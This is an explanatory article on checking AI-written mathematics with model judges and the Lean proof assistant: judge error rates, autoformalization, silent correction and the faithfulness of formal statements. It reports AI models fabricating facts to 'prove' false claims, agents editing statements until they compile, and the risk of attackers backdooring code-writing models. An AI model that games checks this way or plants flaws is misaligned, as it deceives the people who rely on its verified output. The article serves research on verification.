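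Kong and colleagues also trained a model specifically to judge proofs. It judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight judgements are favourable. On 94 proofs it had not seen in training, it still accepted 15 per cent of the invalid ones.

Judging a proof repeatedly helps less than one might expect, because a model that misses an error once is likely to miss it again. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 incorrect proofs of two hard olympiad problems, and it accepted seven. Neither taking the majority of five judgements nor showing GPT-5 a correct solution fixed this. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, nine frontier models acting as judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

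Models used as judges can also be too ready to agree. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) was to prove a false statement. Some models invented algebraic facts to do so, and nearly every frontier judge gave their proofs 0.9 out of 1. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the strongest model "proved" false theorems about 29 per cent of the time, and concludes that verification must come from a source "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement". A proof assistant's kernel is such a source, so its verdicts are also useful as a training signal.

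Some methods do better. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a judge that examined every step found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid research-level proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones. This is promising, but the sample is small. A judge that misses a quarter of all flaws would still catch all 10 about 6 per cent of the time. Reference solutions can also help. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), cheap models with a reference solution graded proofs about as accurately as frontier models. This is useful for marking exams, but a new theorem has no reference solution.

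### Finding one right answer among 500

A judge's error rate matters most when right answers are rare. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 per cent. The model can therefore solve the problem nearly every time if it gets 500 attempts and something can pick out a right one.

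On average, 5 of the 500 attempts are right. A sound checker accepts those 5 and rejects the other 495. A judge that passes every right answer and only 2 per cent of wrong ones accepts the same 5 plus about 10 wrong ones, so about a third of the answers it accepts are right.

The table repeats the calculation with the error rates from Kong and colleagues. It is still only an illustration, and probably pessimistic, because most wrong attempts are easier to spot than the proofs in that benchmark.

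| Judge | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Accepted out of 500 | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | 100% | 0% | 5 | 100% |
| Made-up judge | 100% | 2% | 15 | 34% |
| Specially trained judge, eight readings | 79% | 15% | 78 | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 27% | 136 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 312 | 2% |

A judge is useful here only if it accepts wrong answers much less often than the model produces right ones. If the model can't solve the problem at all, a sound checker will reject all 500 answers, but the judge with the 2 per cent error rate will almost certainly accept at least one (the probability is 1 − 0.98^500, or more than 99.99 per cent), and the user will think the problem is solved.

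Asking for formal proofs makes the task harder, because the model has to write a complete proof in Lean. If this lowers its success rate to 1 in 1,000, then 500 attempts have only a 39 per cent chance of including a right one, and it takes about 5,000 to bring that chance back to 99.3 per cent. The lower success rate means more computing time and more unsolved problems, but not more wrong answers.

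### How an accepted result can still be wrong

So far the checker has been perfect and the formal statement has meant what its author intended. In practice, either can fail. If the statement is faithful and the checker made no error, the original claim is true. It follows that, for an accepted result:

P(the result is wrong) ≤ P(the statement is unfaithful) + P(the checker erred)

This holds whether or not the two kinds of error are independent. Suppose that 1 in 50 accepted statements is unfaithful and the checker errs on 1 result in 100,000. The risk is then at most 2.001 per cent. Making the checker ten times more reliable would lower this limit only to 2.0001 per cent, while a careful reader who caught half of the unfaithful statements would lower it to about 1 per cent.

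The first term is usually larger because each new result needs its own statement, often with new definitions, while every result relies on the same few checkers, which all their users test. Lecture notes from MIT call this "specification risk". *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) examines ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with complete Lean proofs. Four weeks later, people still disagreed about whether the formal statement of one result meant what OpenAI claimed. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements that people had to read only 55.6 kilobytes, but the statements contained 218 definitions written for the purpose, so reading them took expertise.

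A large search can increase the risk of proving a formal statement that doesn't match the original problem. Such a statement is often easier to prove than a faithful one, so if a model can rewrite the statement on each of 500 attempts, the attempt that succeeds may well have changed the problem. It is safer to settle the statement before the search begins and keep it unchanged.

The second term can also grow if someone is looking for bugs in the checker. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel and a separately written checker both accepted a false, AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture in the summer of 2026. A rate of 1 in 100,000 for accidental errors is of little use when an author is trying to cause one. For important results, users can run several checkers. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura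 says that two of Lean's checkers now have proofs of correctness.

### De Moura's case for proving software correct

De Moura thinks AI-written software should come with proofs. AI produces code much faster than people can review it, and reviewers grow careless when the code is usually good. Attackers could also tamper with a model so that it writes code with subtle flaws that get past a known test suite. A proof covers every input, including those an attacker would choose. He argues that AI is removing the old objection that proofs take too much work.

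People still have to write the specifications. De Moura's shortcut is to write a slow program that is obviously correct and have the AI prove that a fast version always gives the same results. He also wants the checker to be open source and independent of the company that supplies the AI, since a vendor that provides both has a conflict of interest.

De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote it in Lean and proved that, for files under one gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. The example shows why his claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" needs a qualification. The same kind of theorem would hold for a "compressor" and decompressor that both left every file unchanged. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests, which check things the theorem leaves out.

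Later evidence supports the claim about cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs rule out certain kinds of flaw but do not show that the libraries do everything their users want.

### Questions with no formal statement

Most questions that people ask a model cannot be stated as Lean theorems, such as whether a patient should have an operation or whether an essay is persuasive. Even some mathematics has been hard to translate. *Pipeline for Verifying LLM-Generated Mathematical Solutions* (Sazonova, Shmelkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from small models that checks solutions by translating them into Lean. The system could not handle geometry or most higher mathematics.

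In mathematics this limit is moving quickly. Hales reports that by September 2026 AI had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. In other fields, people can often formalise part of an answer. A model could prove that it calculated the repayments on a loan correctly, but not that the customer should take the loan. To decide that, people still have to rely on evidence and judgement, including that of other models.

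### Is belief in Lean an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks mathematicians should accept a claim only once they have tried to doubt it and convinced themselves that it is true. For example, someone who tries to picture a straight line meeting a circle in three points soon sees why it can't, and understands lines and circles better as a result. Lean automates the sceptic's part, but a certificate doesn't give its reader that understanding.

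One reply is that mathematicians already defer to one another. In *Proof in the Time of Machines*, Granville (2023) writes that they build on published results that they "assume and hope" are correct. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible to people, but even they accept that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes.

A checker's reliability is also easier to test than an expert's. Anyone can rerun the checker, and Lean (2026) invites people to build their own kernels, since disagreements between kernels expose bugs. DeMillo and Lipton object that a reader must still trust the model's hidden reasoning, the translation into Lean, the kernel and the software beneath it. They are right about the kernel and the software, but the reader doesn't need to trust the model's reasoning. A valid proof of the right statement shows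 that the theorem is true, even if the reasoning that led to it was nonsense.

None of this answers Friedman's point about understanding. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, the blogger sunshowers (2026) argues that formal systems exist to separate whether a result is valid from whether anyone understands it. Validity is enough for a bank's customers, who need the withdrawal function to work and will never read its proof. But a mathematician who wants to use the idea behind a proof on another problem still has to study the proof.

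## How is a model's ordinary reasoning translated into Lean?

Most models reason in ordinary language, which Lean can't check until it is translated. Usually a second model does the translation, which researchers call autoformalization. A prover, often a third model, then looks for a proof, and Lean's kernel checks any proof it finds. Systems differ in how much of the original answer they translate.

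| What goes into Lean | What acceptance means | What rejection means |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final claim | The claim is true as translated, but the solution may still be nonsense | The claim may be false, or the translator or prover may have failed |
| Every step of a written solution | Each step follows from the premises in its translation | At least one step is wrong, badly translated or too hard for the prover |
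| All the reasoning, which the model writes in Lean from the start | The proof is valid | A command failed or the proof is unfinished, but the theorem may still be true |

### Checking only the final claim

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid, since crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. If only the final claim goes into Lean, the theorem is 16/64 = 1/4, and Lean proves it by computing.

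Translating only the final answer into Lean is good enough when only the answer matters. FANS, a system described in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026), turns each candidate answer into a Lean theorem and chooses among those it can prove. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a training method, an answer is chosen by vote and counts only if it is proved in Lean. Proving the answer is also easier than checking the solution, because the prover can use any argument. On a set of 150 problems, Sazonova and colleagues found that an answer-only version of their system could confirm about seven more answers than the version that checks solutions.

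### Turning a step into a theorem

To check a solution, the translator has to turn each step into a theorem of its own, with the step's premises as hypotheses. Take the step "x² = x, so x = 1". A literal translation is:

```
theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = x) : x = 1 := by sorry
```

Here ℝ is the type of real numbers, and the prover's job is to replace `sorry` with a proof. It can't, because the statement is false for x = 0, so the check catches the mistake. But a translator might notice that the author divided by x and add the missing condition:

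```
theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = x) (hx : x ≠ 0) : x = 1 := by sorry
```

This version is easy to prove by dividing both sides by x, so the step passes and no one notices that the solution is missing the answer x = 0.

Adding the condition is sometimes right. If x is positive in the problem, x ≠ 0 belongs in the theorem, and leaving it out would make a correct step look wrong. The translator therefore needs access to the problem and the earlier steps.

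In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this kind of mistake silent correction. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions, had a model introduce an error into each one, and gave both versions to eight translators. The four specialised translators often turned incorrect steps into provable theorems, while the four general-purpose models did so much less often. The specialised translator that handled correct steps best was also the most prone to silent correction. In one example, which started from 3^x = 5, the model had changed a correct 45 to 51. The translator made x a natural number instead of a real one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so anything follows from that premise, including the wrong answer. Developers train the specialised translators to produce provable statements, which probably encourages such changes.

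Models that translate whole proofs also tend to correct errors in them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed one number, symbol or step in each proof and asked seven models to translate the result. When the change was to a number in a competition proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original number in 96 per cent of the cases where a judge could tell. ProofBridge, a model built for translating proofs, did so in 61 per cent. When one altered proof called for rewriting 4 as 5², ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2². A model should make such corrections when it is trying to prove the theorem, but not when it is checking the proof for errors.

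A translation can also leave out the reason for a step. If the theorem for "cross out the sixes" is just 16/64 = 1/4, the step passes. To catch the mistake, the translator would have to state the general rule the model applied.

### Safe: four verdicts and a score

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, describe what they believe is the first system to use Lean 4 to check a model's ordinary-language reasoning. Safe chooses the best of five solutions to a problem. A model splits each solution into steps, and GPT-4o decides whether a step needs checking and, if so, writes a theorem for it. One problem asks for the original price of a shirt that costs $14.40 after a 60 per cent discount, and a step concludes that it was $36. The translation amounts to:

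```
theorem shirt (sale original : ℝ)
    (h₁ : sale = 14.40) (h₂ : sale = 0.4 * original) :
    original = 36 := by sorry
```

Lean can check this arithmetic but not whether "60 per cent off" means 0.4 times the original price, because the translator made that a hypothesis.

Safe allows up to three attempts at a translation that compiles and 16 attempts at a proof. Each step then gets one of four verdicts:

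- The step needs no check, for example because it only repeats something.
- The translation failed.
- The translation succeeded and the prover found a proof.
- The translation succeeded but the prover found no proof.

Safe never tries to disprove a step, so the last verdict does not mean that the step is false. Liu and colleagues therefore don't reject a solution over one unproved step. A tiny neural network takes only the sequence of verdicts as input, not the mathematics, and returns a score between 0 and 1. It was trained on about 2,000 solutions whose final answers were known to be right or wrong. Safe then combines this score with one from a process reward model, a language model that predicts from the steps whether they will lead to a correct answer. The combination is a weighted product, so a score near zero from either source counts heavily against the solution.

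The researchers tested four models on GSM8K (primary-school problems), MATH-500 (high-school problems) and CollegeMath. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH-500:

| Model | One attempt | Best of five, chosen by a reward model | Best of five, chosen by Lean verdicts | Best of five, chosen by Safe | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
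| Llama 3 8B | 26.1 | 34.7 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 40.8 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 62.6 |

The Lean verdicts alone did worse than the best reward model, and the combination did better than either. Safe came first in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, but never by more than three points. Some of the gain comes from combining two scores. A pair of ordinary reward models reached 59.6 per cent for Llama 3.1, almost the same as Safe, though the best such pair reached only 50.1 per cent for DeepSeekMath. Safe also needs four to eight times as many model queries as a process reward model.

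The same project produced FormalStep, a set of 30,809 Lean statements for testing provers. They come from 43,652 steps that Llama 3.1 wrote while solving 500 problems, so about 71 per cent of the steps became valid Lean. (The paper gives 72.2 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts.) DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 25,017 of the statements, or 81 per cent. A model acting as judge rated 19 per cent of the statements poor matches for the original steps.

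The verdict on a single step was weak evidence about whether the final answer was right. Of the steps with proofs, 57 per cent came from solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 40 per cent of the steps where the prover failed. The evidence was weak partly because of translation errors, and partly because a solution with many valid steps can still go wrong elsewhere.

### Solutions written to be translated

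Sazonova and colleagues make translation easier by changing how the model writes its solution. Their solver, Qwen3-8B, has to write a series of lemmas. Each lemma has a single conclusion, and its premises can come only from the problem, earlier lemmas or well-known facts. One small model translates the facts and lemmas, a script checks that no important information is missing, and another small model proves them. Lean then tries to link the lemmas into a proof of the whole theorem, because a solution's steps can all be valid and still not prove its conclusion.

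The system was tested on 150 problems from MATH-500, chosen to leave out most of those that are nearly impossible to formalise. Of the solutions it accepted, 98 per cent were correct, but it accepted only 61 per cent of the correct solutions. It rejects a solution as soon as a translation doesn't compile or a proof attempt fails, so a rejection can mean either that the solution is wrong or that the system couldn't check it. An interactive mode lets a user correct the translation and continue.

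On ten very easy problems, only 82 per cent of the accepted solutions were correct. The solver sometimes wrote a muddled solution to an easy problem, and Lean proved the theorem without using that solution.

In an early test, the team compared how the Lean system and Qwen judged 200 solutions, of which 150 were wrong or badly explained. Qwen approved all 50 good solutions and 85 of the bad ones. The Lean system approved 43 of the good solutions and none of the bad. The problems were easy and none involved geometry, so the result may not hold for harder mathematics.

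### "No proof found" and "false"

A prover can fail because the theorem is false, because the proof is too hard to find in the time allowed, or because Mathlib lacks something the proof needs. To show that the theorem is false, it has to prove the negation. For the literal translation of "x² = x, so x = 1", this takes three lines:

```
theorem step_false : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 = x → x = 1 := by
  intro h
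  have h0 := h 0 (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h0
```

The proof assumes that the claim holds for every x, applies it to 0 and gets 0 = 1, a contradiction. The negation has to apply to the whole claim. "If x² = x, then x ≠ 1" negates only the conclusion, and it is also false, because x = 1 is a solution.

A system that tries to prove both a theorem and its negation can return three verdicts: proved, refuted or inconclusive. A refutation is much more informative than a failed search, but it still depends on the translation. If the problem says that x is positive and the translator leaves this out, the system can refute the Lean statement even though the original claim is true.

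Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2025) built HERMES, which uses these verdicts while the model is still working on the problem. When the model reaches an important step, it pauses and sends the step to a translator, which writes it in Lean. Another call turns the Lean statement back into English, and the model compares this with what it wrote. A prover then tries to prove the statement and its negation in parallel. If the step is refuted, the model can revise it. If it is proved, HERMES stores it and can use it as a hypothesis when checking later steps.

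With HERMES, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 50 to 70 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and from 25.6 to 33.6 per cent on HARDMath2, a set of harder problems. An upgraded version of Safe, with the same translator and prover as HERMES, reached 60 and 30.3 per cent by choosing among five finished solutions. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points, but HERMES also did better on the larger benchmarks. Being able to correct a mistake before building on it probably helps the model.

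*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first wrong step in a finished proof. It first breaks the proof into small moves, because a strong prover can skip over a mistake. If a proof argues from a to b and then from b to c, showing that a implies c doesn't check either move. FaithSieve sends Lean only the more suspicious moves and some of the moves before them, and it treats a search that runs out of time as inconclusive.

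GPT-5.4 with FaithSieve gave the right verdict, including the location of any error, on 81 per cent of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72 per cent when it judged the proofs directly. When Wang and colleagues loosened the check on whether each Lean statement matched its step, the figure fell to 71 per cent. The system reached 73 per cent without Lean, so badly translated evidence was worse than none. The full system used about 137 times as many tokens as direct judging, but extra computing alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate test with a smaller model, FaithSieve scored 61 per cent, while spending the same number of tokens on 241 repeated judgements gave 51 per cent.

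### Steps that resist translation

Some sentences in a solution contain no claim to prove. "Let x be the number of apples" introduces notation, and "let's try induction" states a plan. Cornish and colleagues set aside 2,298 of their 15,082 original steps because those steps only defined or declared something.

Geometry is difficult to translate because a written proof may rely on a diagram to show that a point lies between two others or inside a triangle, and the translator has to state these facts explicitly. Mathlib also has fewer declarations about geometry (about 5,800) than about algebra (more than 56,000), according to a count by Ospanov and colleagues. In their sample of steps that HERMES could neither prove nor refute, geometry was the most common topic. Fewer than 3 per cent of the FormalStep statements are about geometry.

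"Without loss of generality" can be hard to translate correctly. Here is a false proof that a² ≥ ab for all positive numbers a and b: "Without loss of generality, assume a ≥ b. Multiply both sides by a." The error is in the first step, because the claim isn't symmetric: swapping a and b changes it to b² ≥ ab. The original claim is false for a = 1 and b = 2, where a² = 1 and ab = 2. The multiplication is valid once a ≥ b is assumed. A translator that works one step at a time will probably add a ≥ b to the hypotheses, and every theorem it writes will be provable. The mistake appears only when someone tries to combine the steps into a proof for all positive a and b.

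Facts about the world can't be proved in Lean, but a translator can state them as premises. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions about law and medicine, using first-order logic and the solver Z3 instead of Lean. In one example, a model has to decide whether Charlie, who was born in 2005, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in its reasoning is that Charlie is at most 18. This doesn't follow from the birth year alone, so VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The solver then confirms the step. VeriCoT labels a step a contradiction if it conflicts with what is already established, and ungrounded if it can't find sufficient premises for it.

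Even specialists can confuse an unproved step with a refuted one. Feng and colleagues write that if the step had wrongly said "at most 15", the premise would contradict it. But an age of 14 satisfies both "at most 18" and "at most 15", so the step would only be unproved.

VeriCoT could verify every step in only 15 per cent of answers about tax law and 25 per cent of answers about biomedicine. In law, 87 per cent of the verified answers were right, compared with 80 per cent of all answers. In biomedicine, the figures were 84 and 81 per cent. The premises still need checking, and VeriCoT uses a language model for that. VeriCoT's advantage is that it lists for the reader exactly what the argument assumes.

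### Reasoning in Lean from the start

If the model writes its reasoning in Lean, only the question needs translating. Lean checks each tactic as it runs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats every tactic that runs without an error as a verified step, even if the whole proof fails.

Lean can accept a step that leaves the proof impossible to finish, even when the theorem is true. Suppose a model has to prove that if x² = x, then x = 0 or x = 1. With the tactic `right`, the model commits to proving the second option. Lean accepts this step, but the remaining goal is x = 1, which doesn't follow from x² = x.

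Writing Lean is also harder for a model than writing English. In a training experiment, *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) required a model to reason in ordinary language and then write a complete Lean proof. The model earned the reward for a verified proof only 14 per cent of the time on one set of logic questions and 4 per cent on another. When a proof did compile, it was usually a single automatic tactic that had little in common with the model's earlier reasoning.

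### Did the written steps produce the answer?

If every step of a solution passes and the translations are faithful, the written argument is valid, but the model may not have used it to find its answer. A model might remember from its training data that 16/64 is 1/4, and then explain that both numbers are divisible by 16. Lean would accept this explanation even though the model didn't use it to find the answer, because the kernel's verdict doesn't depend on where a proof came from.

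The one-tactic proofs in the training experiment show that a model's formal proof can differ greatly from its reasoning. The results of Gui and colleagues show this too, since their models often proved the theorem in their own way when asked to translate someone else's proof. Neither experiment tested whether the written reasoning caused the answer. To test this, a researcher would have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

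HERMES gives the model its verdicts before the model answers, so they can affect the answer. When Ospanov and colleagues removed the prover model and left only Lean's built-in solvers, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1 on the AIME fell from 67 to 50 per cent. This drop suggests that the checks affect some answers, but it doesn't show which written steps the model relied on.

This matters for predicting what the model will do next, though not for checking whether 16/64 is 1/4. A model that simplifies fractions by crossing out matching digits, but leaves this out of its explanation, could give a correct explanation for 16/64 and still get 12/24 wrong.

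## How do we know the formal statement says what was meant?

Lean can confirm that a formal statement has a proof, but only a reader can judge whether the statement expresses what was meant. The Lean Language Reference treats these as separate questions, and even the strictest proof check it describes depends on someone having stated the claim correctly.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard's Lean version amounts to this:

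```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by sorry
```

The statement compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It is missing the hypotheses 0 < a, 0 < b and 0 < c. This mistake does little harm, because anyone who tries to prove the theorem will fail and find out why, but mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous.

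### How a statement goes wrong

Leaving out a hypothesis often makes a theorem false, but not always. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. In one textbook exercise about linear maps, the Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. The audit calls this condition essential, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions, by the axiom of choice, so the Lean version is a true generalization of the textbook's.

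Hypotheses can also contradict each other, and then any conclusion follows. One problem in the CombiBench collection required N to be the smallest period of a pattern. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period, but under the definition it used, 0 is always a period. No object could satisfy all the hypotheses, so a prover could derive the conclusion from the contradiction without doing any combinatorics.

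The order of quantifiers matters too. A continuous function f on a closed interval has a maximum, which means there is an x such that, for every y, f(y) ≤ f(x). Swapping the quantifiers gives "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is true of any function because x can be y itself.

Some mistakes come from Lean's conventions, such as x / 0 = 0. Like truncated subtraction, this causes no contradiction, because the laws of division carry conditions: (x / y) · y = x requires y ≠ 0. But it can change what a statement means. In ordinary mathematics, the equation 1/x = 0 has no solution. In Lean it has one:

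```
theorem has_solution : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

Similarly, the real square root of −1 is 0, and the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse is the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the matrix convention made an AI agent's formal statement false. A textbook states that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes that the matrices are invertible, but the agent's Lean version doesn't include this assumption. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every hypothesis but doesn't contain the identity.

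A statement can look right and still depend on a bad definition or a symbol with an unusual meaning. If an earlier line makes ≤ stand for a relation that always holds, then 130 ≤ 100 is easy to prove. Similar mistakes can happen by accident. When Claude Opus 5.5 tried to count the different group structures on a set of n elements, Lean used its standard multiplication on that set in the comparison, so the count became 1 and the theorem was false for n = 4.

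Other formal statements cover less than the original. A problem may ask for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version contains only the inequality.

Sometimes the original statement is itself incomplete. One published theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ without requiring ℓ to be at least 2, so the bound fails when ℓ is 1 and the logarithm is 0. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) give this example in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They wrote Lean statements for the main results of 50 papers in a leading journal and found that seven of the papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. They also found that experts in some fields leave the meaning of a term to the context. A "solution" of a differential equation, for example,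 can be an ordinary function or one of several weaker notions.

### How much there is to read

Anyone who knows some Lean can check the two-line Fermat statement. Other statements need far more reading, because Mathlib lacks the definitions they use. Buzzard points to a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

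The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in 2026. The formal statement comes from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. The file containing it imports over 250,000 lines of that library, but only about 5,600 of them contain definitions that affect the theorem's meaning. They define all the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib still lacks. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

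Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers by how hard the main theorem would be to state in Lean. Mathlib already had every definition needed for 40 of them. Another 74 were in the two hardest categories, and the team formalised none of these. Mathlib still lacks many of the basic definitions in Riemannian geometry, Lie theory and several other fields.

With AI-written code, a reader also has to check that the code states the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with code, and in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 is about Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main theorems.

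Buzzard's totals don't quite agree. He also says that around 45 per cent of the papers came with code, which would be about 325 papers, but 290 papers would be only 40 per cent. With either total, the code misses the main theorem in 12 or 13 per cent of cases.

### Expert readers

The obvious test is to have someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean read the statement. This may take less training than expected. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that about ten hours of classes were enough to check with confidence that an AI had correctly stated the theorems in Taylor's own papers. Authors have an advantage, since they know what they meant.

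Experts still miss errors in formal statements. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing their 50 statements by hand, and then reviewed each one in depth. They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors, and encouraged the models to test special cases in Lean. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. The team fixed these before releasing the collection, and by October 2026 nobody had found any more.

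Experts also disagree. Zhang and colleagues had three people judge the same translations without seeing the automatic grades. Each pair of reviewers agreed on between 76 and 91 per cent of the cases. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as faithful. One translation omitted the condition that a certain map preserves multiplication, because in Mathlib the map's type already guarantees it. Only one of the three reviewers accepted this.

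### Model readers

People who can't read Lean can have a model translate the statement back into English and compare the result with the original, as HERMES does automatically. But the model may recognise the theorem and describe the intended version instead of the one in the code. Shown the faulty `fermat`, it might well write "no positive whole numbers", although the code doesn't require the numbers to be positive.

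A model can also grade the formal statement directly. Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. They tested this rule on 59 translations by Harmonic's Aristotle system. The rule agreed with the majority of the human reviewers in 54 cases, or 92 per cent. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances, but only 10 of the 13 rejections.

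The team then used the rule to measure how often Lean statements that compile also keep the intended meaning. Their own agent, built on GPT-5.2, produced Lean that compiled for 198 of 227 university-level statements, but the judges accepted only 131. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of the others were translation errors. The repair process was part of the problem, because an agent that keeps editing a statement until it compiles can easily change its meaning. When the agent could see Lean's error messages, the share of its statements that compiled rose by 49 percentage points, but the share that the judges accepted rose by only 27.

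Newer models do much better, which makes the judge's own errors matter more. The judge, GPT-5.2, accepted 83 per cent of the statements from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and rejected 54 translations that compiled. A closer review by two other models found translation errors in only four of those 54. In one case GPT-5.2 gave nearly identical translations scores of 10 and 2.

As translators improve, people who check the statements a judge rejects will find fewer real errors. Suppose a judge rejects 10 per cent of faithful statements and accepts 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. If 30 per cent of a translator's statements are unfaithful, 79 per cent of the judge's rejections are correct. If only 1 per cent are unfaithful, 8 per cent of the rejections are correct.

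Asking a model to look for specific errors produces even more false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of 92 problems and asked it about six kinds of error in each. It found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its reports were correct. Such reports are useful for deciding what a person should look at, but not as a final verdict. The formalisation project *M2F* (2026) uses model reviewers in this limited way, because a reviewer may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the statement.

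### Tests inside Lean

Lean can help compare two formal statements. Suppose one version of Fermat's theorem requires a, b and c to be positive, and another requires only a and b to be positive. They are equivalent, because if a and b are positive then aⁿ + bⁿ is positive, so c can't be 0. A metric called BEq counts two statements as equivalent if a prover can derive each from the other.

BEq tests whether two formal statements are equivalent by trying to prove each from the other. A strong enough prover could do this for any two true theorems, because a true theorem follows from any statement. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, follows from 2 + 2 = 4. BEq therefore limits the prover and checks that each proof really uses the other statement. This makes its positive results reliable, but it often fails to certify a pair. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 183 pairs of translations that their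 judges had accepted, and an expert had also approved one translation in each pair. It certified 113 pairs (62 per cent) overall, and about half of the pairs whose translations were written differently. A failure doesn't show that the statements differ, and the method needs at least one trusted version to start from.

People can test a definition on small cases without needing a second version of it. Someone who defines "prime" can ask Lean to prove that 7 is prime and that 1 and 9 are not. Trying 0 in the `fermat` statement reveals its mistake. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a large collection of research problems in Lean that includes 2,144 such tests. They can expose a wrong definition only in the cases someone thought to test.

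*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) extends this idea to whole theorems. A model lists claims that should follow from the original statement, claims that should imply it, and claims that should do neither. The system translates these into Lean and checks whether the predicted relations hold for the formal statement. On 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements, it caught 90 per cent of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the faithful ones. A model acting as judge caught 63 per cent of the unfaithful ones. But a model writes the test claims and predicts the results, so if it misreads the original statement, the tests will repeat the misreading.

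### What the benchmark audits found

Misstated problems have affected the scores that AI developers report. One of the best-known collections, miniF2F, has 488 competition problems. In 2025 Ospanov and colleagues published *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, a detailed human audit of the collection with repaired statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues later ran automatic checkers on the two repaired versions of the collection and still found eight provable faults in each.

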